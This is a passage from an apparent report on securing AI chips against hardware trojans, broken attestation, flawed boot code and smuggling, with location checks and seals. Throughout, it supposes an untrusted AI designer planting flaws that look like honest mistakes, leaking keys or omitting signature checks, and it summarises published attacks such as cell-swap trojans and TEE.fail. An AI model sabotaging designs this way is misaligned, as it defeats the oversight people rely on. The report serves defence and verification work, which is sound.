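The three misses could have come from poor pictures or from cells that really look the same. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the published pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, lined up 50 examples of each type, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removes dirt and noise that affect single pictures. They then scored the similarity of two types by the share of vias that match. For example, two kinds of OR gate with 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, score 0.75.

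Their software finds replaced cells by checking whether a cell fits another type better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dust makes a cell fit every type worse, so it rarely changes which type fits best. The researchers found all 24 replaced cells this way, including the three that the blue team had missed.

Compared with the older method, Dorschel and colleagues' method reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28. But it increased them from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65, where the software misidentified bright spots in the pictures as vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend using the two methods together.

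However, the red team had picked its changes at random. A knowledgeable attacker would swap two cells that look alike, and all four libraries contain such pairs. The 28-nanometre library has five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries have one each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres scores 0.97. Many of these pairs are a gate and its inverse, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are equal.

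Inverting one signal can defeat a security check. In the layout of Ibex, a small open processor, the researchers swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version, without changing the wiring. In both, the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a privileged operation then always allowed it. Any test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose this trojan, and the researchers note that a trojan with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps. They did not manufacture the altered processors.

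Better microscopes alone would not solve the problem. Cells in the 28-nanometre library have an average similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the other three libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to be even more alike in smaller processes, though they examined only one library per process. Their prediction matters because AI chips use far smaller processes than 28 nanometres.

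They propose designing the chip without the ambiguous cells. When they told the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, Ibex grew by only 0.013 percent, and its timing and power use worsened by less than 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is honest and that the attacker only swaps cells within one library. If an AI produces the layout, the company has to check for itself that the layout contains none of the banned cell types. A short script can do this by listing the cell types in the file. Without this check, the AI could build the security block from cells that are easy to swap, and an accomplice at the factory could then swap them.

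### Trojans that pictures may miss

Factories add impurities called dopants to silicon to determine how each transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) showed that changing the dopants in existing transistors can alter a circuit without adding or moving any wires. All the wiring layers look right, so the chip passes an optical comparison with a known good one. The paper demonstrated the attack on a circuit based on Intel's random-number generator and on another hardened against side channels. The company's security block needs both kinds of circuit, and both are hard to cover with proofs.

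A year later, *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* reported that electron microscopes can reveal such changes after all. The technique, passive voltage contrast, makes differently doped regions appear brighter or darker under the beam. Engineers already used it to analyse chip failures, and the researchers applied it to a chip made for the experiment. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good images of a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. The cost may be acceptable for a security block that occupies a small corner of the chip.

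The capacitor attack that Tegmark and Omohundro mention comes from *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016). The trojan can be as small as a single gate and fits into empty space in a finished layout. The capacitor's charge leaks away when the wire that feeds it stops switching, so the trojan resets itself. The researchers had a processor manufactured with the trojan. A program written to trigger it could take full control of the processor, but a varied set of ordinary programs did not activate the trojan.

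An attacker has to balance hiding from tests against hiding from microscopes. A dopant trojan adds no circuitry to the chip, but it can use only the circuits already there, so it can hardly have an elaborate trigger and is more likely to show up in functional tests. Tests are very unlikely to set off A2's trigger, but A2 requires added circuitry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) notes that stripping and scanning a limited area may reveal even analog trojans such as A2. Puschner's blue team found all 16 added cells, but those were ordinary logic cells, not custom analog circuits.

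Yang, Hicks and colleagues assume an honest layout and study attacks at the factory, because an attack is harder there than during layout. If an AI put the trojan in the layout file, the finished chip would match the file, so comparing the two would not reveal it. A sensible precaution is to have trusted software check, before manufacture, that everything at the transistor level belongs to an approved cell in an approved position, which would expose a custom circuit.

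Researchers have proposed ways to make such additions harder:

- *T-TER* (2019) protects the most important wires with tamper-evident routing, so that nobody can connect a trojan to them without disturbing the wires around them.
- *TroLLoc* (2024) hardens the layout and combines this with logic locking, which adds gates that work properly only with a secret key.
- Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, propose detecting analog trojans from within the chip while it runs.

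*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024), a paper by the organisers of a contest between trojan designers and defenders, calls further progress on such defences an urgent need. Logic locking also helps less when an AI has placed the extra gates, because the AI knows their key and could pass it on.

### Looking through the silicon

A laboratory that destroys a chip to inspect it cannot be certain that the other chips are the same. X-ray ptychography can map a chip's transistors without damaging it, but it needs a light source the size of a building, and someone could swap or alter the chip on the way there or back.

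*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a method for inspecting a chip already soldered to its board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still weakly detect. The inspector removes the infrared-blocking filter from a digital camera, shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographs the lowest wiring through the silicon. This requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon bare, as many packages in phones do. An AI chip's heat sink covers that side, so an inspector would have to take the picture before assembly or remove the heat sink.

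The pictures resolve details down to about a micrometre. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the pictures can't show what kind of gate it is. They show memory blocks, converters and the general texture of the logic.

Huang combines infrared pictures with self-tests, in which a chip runs its own circuits and reports the results. A trojan would need extra circuits to fake the right answers. If the test mixes enough of the chip's internal state into its answer, those circuits become large enough to show in infrared. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, but nobody has yet tested the method against an attacker who knows it.

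In a post on the blog bunniestudios, *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang applies the idea to hidden memory. A designer could add a few kilobytes without noticeably changing a small chip's size or power use, and keep them switched off until someone sends a secret sequence of words. A software search would practically never find them. But even a home-made infrared camera shows every block of memory, and anyone can compare the number of blocks with the design's source code.

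Someone with access to the factory's own memory designs might still add a single row of memory. Huang thinks this would certainly be detectable in older processes and probably at 22 nanometres. The pictures therefore reduce the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes, which is too little for a large malicious program but enough for a copy of a key.

### How many chips to open

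Inspectors have to open a random sample of chips to check individual gates. If 1 percent of the chips have been altered, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If only 0.1 percent were altered, inspectors would need to open about 3,000 chips to keep the risk that low.

A sample of 300 is enough only if the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it recognises only half of them, as the blue team did with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, the sample has to double to 600. The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves, after delivery, or a supplier could set aside unaltered ones for them. At $30,000 for an H100, a sample of 300 costs $9 million.

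Sampling is good at catching widespread changes. An altered mask affects every chip printed from it, so opening one or two may be enough. But if someone swaps ten chips in a delivery of a million, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3 percent chance of including one of them. Ten chips hardly matter for a rule about large training runs, but they could matter a great deal if they hold the keys that authorise updates for all the others.

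#### Faster scanning

Time is a larger obstacle than the price of the chips. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of its 28-nanometre chip. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that pace would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer. It would probably take even longer in practice, because the H100's features are smaller.

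Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to divide the work. A laboratory could strip each of many copies of the chip down to a different layer and photograph all the layers at the same time. It could process several samples of the same layer in parallel, which also helps remove noise. Or it could divide a layer among many electron beams, since machines that write masks already use as many as 260,000 beams each. All of these methods require more equipment, and some use up more chips.

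Using a separate copy of the chip for each layer works well against an altered mask, because every copy contains the same change. The method is poor at catching a trojan when only a few chips are altered, because inspectors see only one layer of each chip. If the trojan shows in only one layer, they need 300 chips for that layer. They don't know which layer it is, so they need 300 chips for every layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspectors could need up to 30,000 chips, which would cost $900 million at the price of an H100.

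Baker and colleagues also mention a faster option, scanning only the security module. If the module has 100,000 cells, photographing its lowest layer at the blue team's pace takes about two and a half hours. One microscope could photograph 300 samples in a month, not counting preparation time.

But even a perfect security module offers no protection if it doesn't control the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a module could be a decoy, so inspectors would also have to trace its connections to the circuits it is supposed to control. They may also have to scan the memory that holds the chip's first start-up program, because malicious firmware could give a false report about itself, much like Thompson's compiler.

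The picture must also match the design that people reviewed. Inspectors can check this by reconstructing the circuit from the layout, as engineers already do when they investigate failures or patent disputes. They can also rerun the design tools and compare the results, but these tools don't always produce the same layout twice, and running them on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. For a small module, reconstructing the circuit and running an equivalence check on it seems more practical.

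### Trusted factories

If the relying party controls or has vetted the factory, it has less need to search for changes made there. The US Department of Defense started its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004, at first with IBM's factories. The department also accredits companies that make masks, package chips or test chips, since a dishonest employee at any of these stages could interfere.

The programme depends on commercial factories, which can change owners or fall behind the newest technology. IBM handed its chip factories to Abu Dhabi-owned GlobalFoundries in 2015, and three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process. The department stayed with the company and in 2023 agreed a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. GlobalFoundries' most advanced process in the United States is in the 12-nanometre class, while the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H100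 on a 4-nanometre-class process.

Older processes fit far fewer transistors into the same area. Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip from 2017, has 21 billion transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion on a chip of about the same size. A government that insisted on the older process would get much slower AI chips or would have to buy and power many more of them. To narrow this gap, the US government in 2024 awarded Intel, which develops its own leading-edge processes, up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence and intelligence.

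Baker and colleagues name the Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source of hardware for an inspecting state, but a factory that the US government trusts gives China no assurance. Under an agreement between rivals, each side might instead watch the other's production or make its own chips from the same public design.

A trusted factory also doesn't protect against the designer, because it would build the AI's 31-bit password check into the chip exactly as designed.

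#### Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing lets an advanced factory help make a chip without seeing the whole design. The advanced factory makes the transistors and the finest wiring. A trusted factory, which may use older equipment, then adds the coarser wiring on top. The advanced factory sees many gates but not all their connections, so it has trouble telling which ones store the key or check permissions. The partly finished wafers must fit the machines and tolerances of both factories, which makes production more complicated.

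Researchers showed in 2013 that an attacker can guess most of the missing connections, because layout software places connected gates near each other to keep wires short. To make this harder, designers can move gates apart or lift more wires into the upper layers, but both make the chip slower or larger.

An AI designer weakens split manufacturing further, because it knows every connection. It could send the factory the full netlist, or mark an important gate with an unusual arrangement of filler cells around it. The company could remove such marks by having trusted software place the gates again after the AI finishes. These attacks are an inference, because research on split manufacturing generally assumes that the designer wants to keep the connections secret.

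### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby and colleagues, 2016) proposes using an advanced factory without trusting it. An ASIC is a chip designed for one job. A fast chip from the untrusted factory does the job and supplies a proof that the result is correct. A slower chip from a trusted factory checks the proof and rejects the result if the check fails.

This makes sense only if checking the work takes less computation than doing it. An old method for checking matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, shows how this can be done. Suppose the fast chip returns C as the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. The slow chip picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and calculates A(Br) and Cr. The two results always match if C is right, and differ at least half the time if C is wrong.

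Ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³ multiplications, but the check takes only about 3n². For n = 4,096, this is 50 million instead of 69 billion. After 20 checks with new random lists, a wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of passing, and the slow chip has done only about a seventieth of the work. Each r must stay hidden from the fast chip until it delivers C, or the chip could prepare a wrong answer that passes. Real AI calculations also involve rounding, so the slow chip would have to accept small differences.

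Wahby and colleagues use a more general protocol in which the two chips exchange a series of queries and responses about the calculation. They designed the circuits for both chips and modelled a trusted chip made on a 350-nanometre process working with an untrusted chip made on a 7-nanometre process. For a common mathematical transform and an operation used in digital signatures, the pair could match or beat a trusted chip doing the whole calculation alone.

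The fast chip has to do many times as much work as it would without the proof. The method is worth using only when one factory's technology is many years ahead of the other's and the job consists of large, regular, parallel arithmetic. The slow chip also needs values that a trusted party has calculated beforehand.

Unlike inspection, this method covers design flaws as well as manufacturing flaws. The slow chip checks the fast chip's result against the required calculation, regardless of who designed the fast chip or how it produced the result. An untrusted AI could therefore design the fast chip, as long as people can verify the design of the slow one. This too is an inference, though it follows closely from how the protocol works.

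The proof shows only that the result is correct. A fast chip with access to the signing key could return correct signatures while leaking the key through its power use. The proof also doesn't show what else the chip has been doing, so the method can't replace a usage meter. Signing takes so little work that the company might as well do it entirely on the slow chip.

### A small security chip on an older process

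The company could move the security block from the AI chip to a separate small chip, which would not need a leading-edge process. A location check, for example, still works if signing is slow. If the regulator does not account for signing time, each extra millisecond of signing adds at most 150 kilometres to the radius of possible locations.

The Baochip-1x, which Huang helped to design, shows that such chips are practical. According to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, TSMC makes it on a 22-nanometre process, and its package allows infrared inspection. The chip is about 4 millimetres wide and has protected storage for keys, counters that only go up, a random-number generator and a mesh against probing. By early 2026, Huang had handed out hundreds of samples. Most of the RTL is public, including everything that computes on data. The internal bus, the USB interface and analog parts such as the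 voltage regulators remain closed. Huang compares these to wires, whose output should match their input, but concedes that they could in theory contain a backdoor.

Public RTL also lets outsiders find design flaws that inspection under a microscope would miss, because a chip with such a flaw still matches its layout. A reader of Huang's announcement pointed out that the chip's encryption circuit seems to use an old form of masking, which researchers had shown to leak secrets as early as 2005. If the weakness is real, every Baochip-1x has it. Huang, who hadn't designed or reviewed that circuit, thought the reader could well be right. Crossbar, the company behind most of the chip, has published a response.

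But open designs face a commercial disadvantage. Huang explains that certification schemes give a chip a lower score if public source code makes its flaws easier to find. Since large customers demand certificates, makers of security chips usually keep their designs closed. A government that wanted an inspectable chip would probably have to change the certification rules or pay for the chip.

Letting an untrusted AI help design such a chip would be safer than letting it help design a security block inside an AI processor. The chip is small enough that people could prove its logic correct, restrict it to cells that are easy to tell apart, and have a trusted factory make it. Opening 300 samples would also cost little if each is worth a few dollars. People would still need to separately test the physical part of the random-number generator and check whether the chip leaks information through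 its power use.

Baker and colleagues see similar advantages in separate monitoring devices. Both sides of an agreement could vet one simple, open design and attach the devices to existing AI chips, without replacing millions of expensive processors. But a separate device has to infer what the AI chip is doing from its network traffic or power use, which is less precise than counting operations inside the chip. A licensing scheme would therefore need its usage meter and throttle either on the AI chip or in a device on the chip's only data path.

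The separate chip also shows only its own location. An owner could unsolder it, leave it running at the registered address and ship the AI processor abroad. One way to prevent this is to design the processor so that it doesn't work without the separate chip, but that makes security depend partly on the large processor again. The other is to put both chips in an enclosure that nobody can open without leaving a trace.

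## How deployed secure chips, location checks and seals have held up

People already use systems similar to these enclosures, separate security chips and location checks. Outsiders have found serious flaws in many of them, even though, as far as anyone knows, honest experts designed them. A planted flaw in the company's security block could therefore easily pass for another honest mistake.

### Attacks on confidential computing

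Confidential computing lets customers keep data secret from the company whose computers they rent. The processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts any data it sends from there to the computer's memory, and signs statements about the software running inside. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's description of such areas as "tamper-proof against physical access".

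Three attacks published in 2025 contradict that description. Each uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM cost about $50 and defeated both SGX and SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type in current servers.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Design studies of AI chips also rely on estimates of what an attacker can afford, and those could be just as far off.

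The attack broke attestation as well as secrecy. The researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel machine officially rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could sign false reports for any processor, even one with no protection running. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere" because the party checking a report can't tell that it was signed with a stolen key.

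#### What it meant for AI chips

Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged that processor's reports, which let them present a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as if it came from their own machine. Two applications then accepted the machine as protected, although it was running the work unprotected.

The TEE.fail attack did not require the AI chip's own key. A location check should therefore survive it if the check uses only that key and accepts each chip's signature only for that chip. A usage log would fail if it relied on the main processor to report which software was running. This is an inference from how the attack worked, but it supports keeping the trusted computing base on the AI chip or on a separate chip beside it.

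The damage also depended on how many machines shared a key. Secret, a blockchain network whose currency was worth $57 million in total, kept the same master key on every machine that validated its contracts. The researchers obtained the key from one machine, which exposed the whole network's contracts.

#### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise their products will resist attackers with physical access. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) left its earlier position unchanged. In its reply to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel said it would not file an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. It said some newer processors have a mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected. SC Media reports that neither company plans to fix TEE.fail.

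Part of the weakness came from a trade-off Intel made between encryption strength and memory size. Its earlier processors for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect a terabyte on servers, Intel chose a simpler method that does not detect altered or replayed data. Chuang and colleagues report that an update can't change the method in existing processors.

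An untrusted AI could justify a similar weakening as a way to get more memory. That benefit is real, and a reviewer who compared the design with its specification would find no error. The company would have to ask whether the specification covers attackers who own the chip. A cloud customer usually relies on chips owned by a large firm with a reputation to lose, but a government looking for smuggled AI chips may be checking chips that the smuggler owns.

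#### What has happened since

Several blockchain services responded to TEE.fail by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only processors on a list. These measures move trust from the chip to the people who guard the building, so they don't help a government that distrusts those people. The location check is also circular if it depends on keys that the building's owner could extract.

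Researchers have continued to find flaws. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists these among others:

- In January 2026, StackWarp let the operator of a computer interfere with programs inside AMD's protected areas. It affected five generations of processors.
- TDXRay, also from 2026, reconstructed what users had typed into a language model running in an area protected by Intel's TDX. It did this by watching patterns of memory use, without breaking the encryption.
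- On March 31, Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key is part of the hardware, so no update can replace it. Nobody has shown the same attack on current server processors.

The blog also lists a flaw from February 2025 that resembles one of the planted bugs in the Hack@DAC contest. Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure digest function to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could get the processors to accept malicious microcode as a result. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal would depend on the same kind of signature check for its updates.

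Some of the listed problems would remain even with better attestation hardware. In 2022, researchers showed that some vulnerable Intel machines still counted as trusted months after others had published the vulnerability. Somebody has to keep the list of acceptable chips and firmware up to date, because the signature on a report doesn't help if that list is wrong.

### Flaws in read-only boot code

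When a chip starts, it first runs a small program stored in read-only memory. This boot code checks the next program's signature before running it, and every later check depends on the boot code. Manufacturers make the boot code unchangeable so that attackers can't replace it, but this also prevents manufacturers from fixing its flaws.

In June 2026, the firm Paradigm Shift published an attack on the boot code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, introduced in 2018 and 2019. An attacker with the phone and a small circuit board can take control in under two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The attack does not directly break into the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards the phone's keys, but the flaw is permanent in the affected chips.

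Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* traces the fault to a combination of two parts. A USB controller that Apple had bought from Synopsys mishandled certain short messages, and a setting in Apple's code let the mistake reach important memory. The A11 was unaffected because its software reset an address after every message, and later chips have the right setting. Reviewers tend to miss bugs that involve several modules, so a saboteur could split a flaw between two parts so that each half looks harmless.

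Chips from companies other than Apple have had flaws too. MITRE's *TID-220* describes a flaw in the boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, that could be fixed only in newly manufactured consoles. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34740 · Qualcomm · Snapdragon* (2026) records another in the boot code of several Qualcomm chips.

#### A flaw in an open security block

The most relevant case for the company is Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips that MacDonald and colleagues used to test their AI reviewers. Microsoft founded it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, and the following year hired the security firm NCC Group (2023) to audit it. The auditors reported findings in the boot code and other parts.

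In August 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) recorded a new flaw in the boot code of two later versions of Caliptra. Under certain conditions, an attacker could change the firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before it was loaded. Caliptra would then run the changed firmware while its signed reports still described the original. The attacker must already control the firmware of another controller on the chip, and the Caliptra project rated the flaw as medium severity.

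A government relying on attestation could not detect this attack from the reports, because the signature would be valid and the report would list the expected firmware. Chips with either version in read-only memory would presumably keep the flaw. A proof that Caliptra always runs the firmware it reports could have ruled out the flaw, but only if someone had thought to require this and had included the other controller in the model.

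CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification asks manufacturers to use the project's code without changes. This lets many companies share the cost of finding bugs, but any bug they miss ends up in all their chips. The specification leaves protections in the layout, analog parts and testing after manufacture to each manufacturer, and it does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip's package. An audit of Caliptra therefore covers only part of what the owner of a finished chip could attack.

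### Why honest flaws give a saboteur cover

If serious flaws in security chips were rare, finding one in the AI's design would be strong evidence of sabotage. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI planted a flaw. Suppose also that someone discovers a serious flaw in 90 percent of sabotaged designs but in only 1 percent of honest ones. After such a discovery, the probability of sabotage would be

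0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91 percent.

If people discover serious flaws in half of all honest designs, the same calculation gives only 17 percent. The AI could call the flaw a mistake, and people would probably believe it. These percentages are only illustrations, because lists of known flaws leave out undiscovered flaws and designs without flaws. But for complex security processors, the record is much closer to the second case than to the first.

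The company should therefore act without waiting for proof of bad intent. Whatever the cause, it can repair the flaw, look for similar ones and give the next version to a different designer. It should also record how many flaws each AI introduces and where they occur. One weak random-number generator is little evidence of motive, but the company should be suspicious of a designer whose mistakes repeatedly expose keys and never just slow the chip down.

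#### What outsiders contribute

Encouragingly, outside researchers found the Apple flaw, the insecure digest function in AMD's processors and the weaknesses behind TEE.fail, all of which the manufacturers' own reviews had missed or accepted. An outsider also found a well-known flaw in the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. These researchers' methods should also work on chips designed by an AI.

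However, outsiders can take a long time to find a flaw. The attack was published almost eight years after the first A12 phones came out. A planted flaw that stayed hidden that long would outlast the period in which Petrie and Aarne expect an AI chip to matter for the most advanced AI. AI reviewers may find flaws sooner, but smugglers can also use AI to look for them.

Outside reviews also depend on how much information is public. When researchers studied the protection in Nvidia's AI chips for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only the operating-system driver had public source code. They pieced the rest together from scattered documents and experiments, and had to guess how some components work. They reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia.

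Many researchers look for flaws in phones and server processors because millions of people use them. Far fewer would study a security block made for one monitoring agreement. A government that wants the same scrutiny will have to publish the design, give samples to several teams and pay for the flaws they report. It should do this before manufacture where it can, since a flaw in the silicon or in read-only code may be permanent.

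### Fleet Intelligence

Location checks have a much shorter record than secure processors. The largest known system for AI chips is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025 as an optional service. At the time, Nvidia stressed that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the service. By then, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Cloud companies can use it to show US auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

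NVIDIA originally presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to spot overheating, faulty parts and idle machines. It works in four steps:

1. The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent reads data about the chips, such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends it to Nvidia.
3. Once a day or on request, it obtains a report on each chip's firmware and settings, signed with a key on the chip.
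4. Nvidia compares the report with the expected values and records whether the chip has passed.

Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed reports. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without this proof of identity. The chips themselves may not be the obstacle to verifying location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a demonstration that successfully verified the location of H100s, using ordinary servers rented from Google as landmarks.

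A signed report shows which chip sent it, but not where the chip is. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations or when the requirement takes effect, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service combines data from the server with communication delays. The owner controls the server and can falsify its ordinary data. Delays are harder to falsify if a trusted landmark measures them and the chip signs each answer.

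The number of chips covered is also a poor guide to how many smuggled chips the service would catch. Transformer quotes Erich Grunewald of IAPS as saying that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 processors and go straight into a data centre. If the buyers never install the agent, those chips aren't counted in the 100,000. To catch them, Nvidia would have to notice that chips it sold are not reporting, and then find out why.

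An AI could help write the agent at fairly low risk to the location check. The code holds no secret key, and because it is public and easy to replace, outsiders can find a flaw and Nvidia can fix it. The circuit that signs the reports does hold a secret key, and it is neither public nor easy to replace.

#### Faking the surroundings

Some proposals have the chip measure its distance from known servers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus explains that the owner of a private data centre can fake those servers, making a Google server appear to be 5 milliseconds away. The chip must therefore check each server's signature as well as measure the delay. If an AI designer left out the signature check, the chip would still pass every test with genuine servers.

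In the same article, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, describes another method, in which neighbouring machines regularly contact each other so that the others can detect when one is removed. This should work well against the theft of a few chips, but a smuggler who diverts 10,000 processors together also takes the neighbours that would have detected the removal.

### The Chip Security Act

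US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version gave the government 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

The Chip Security Act also leaves the choice of method open. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections would satisfy the bill, so owners might know when inspectors were coming and could move chips back in time. Rehman recommends inspections at random or on very short notice, as in nuclear arms control. Daily location checks would leave owners less time to move chips back.

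In the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

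The two statements can both be true. The H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence show that Nvidia can read a chip's identity and measure a delay. "Untested" is fair if it means that no location check has faced years of attempts by smugglers to defeat it. Confidential computing also worked as intended in ordinary use before researchers attacked the hardware.

Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor for location checks. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a dedicated network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option in the bill.

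On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed from leading lawmakers. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. The bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

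Under the bill, the government could learn where a chip is but could not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. Design flaws would then have worse consequences, because a flawed location check produces a false report, while a flawed licence check could let a smuggled chip run or stop a lawful one.

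### Fingerprints in place of keys

All these location checks fail if the owner can copy a chip's key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences that arise in manufacturing. Their method recognised processors with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

This could help against an untrusted designer as well as a dishonest owner. An AI that designs the key store can build in a leak, but it can't decide in advance how individual chips will differ. A government could record every chip's fingerprint before export and look for a match during later location checks.

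Small tests leave a lot of room for error, however. A method that recognised 100 out of 100 chips could still have a true error rate as high as 3 percent, which would mean up to 3,000 mistakes across the 100,000 processors in Fleet Intelligence. Fingerprints may also change as chips age or heat up. And an owner who measured a chip thoroughly might be able to build a program that imitates its fingerprint, which would be like copying the key. Researchers would have to test the method against people trying to deceive it. Until then, it is safest to require both a fingerprint and a signature, so that an owner has to fake both.

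### Seals

Seals are the simplest form of tamper evidence. The best-known tests of them come from Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US government laboratories.

In the 1990s, the team studied 94 kinds of seals, including electronic ones and some that the US government had developed. Many of the seals protected important goods. The team found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat all 94, which meant opening a seal and then restoring or replacing it without the usual inspection detecting anything.

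By 2006 the number had grown to 244 seals. One person could defeat most of them in about two minutes each, and any of them within about half an hour. At two minutes per server, one person could get past the seals on 10,000 servers in about 333 hours, or just over eight weeks of full-time work.

These times are for people who had studied a seal and practised on samples, and an owner with thousands of sealed servers could do the same. But the team also found that training can make inspectors much better at detecting tampering, because many attacks leave small traces that people notice once they know where to look.

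An AI could design a seal without adding much to this risk, because people can test a seal by attacking it, without understanding every design choice. The inspection procedure needs more care, because an AI that writes the software for comparing photographs of seals could make it ignore one particular kind of damage. A government should test that software with broken seals that the AI has never seen.

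### Enclosures

Enclosures that react to an intrusion have a better record. IBM's 4758, which went on sale in the late 1990s, was a small computer on a plug-in card that stored keys for banks. It erased them if anyone opened or drilled the case or exposed it to extreme temperatures. The card met the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices.

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge nevertheless extracted keys from the card without opening its case. They used a weakness in the commands that its banking software accepted, and IBM then changed the software. Even a perfect enclosure would not protect the company's security block from a flaw like this, and an AI that writes the block's firmware determines which commands it accepts.

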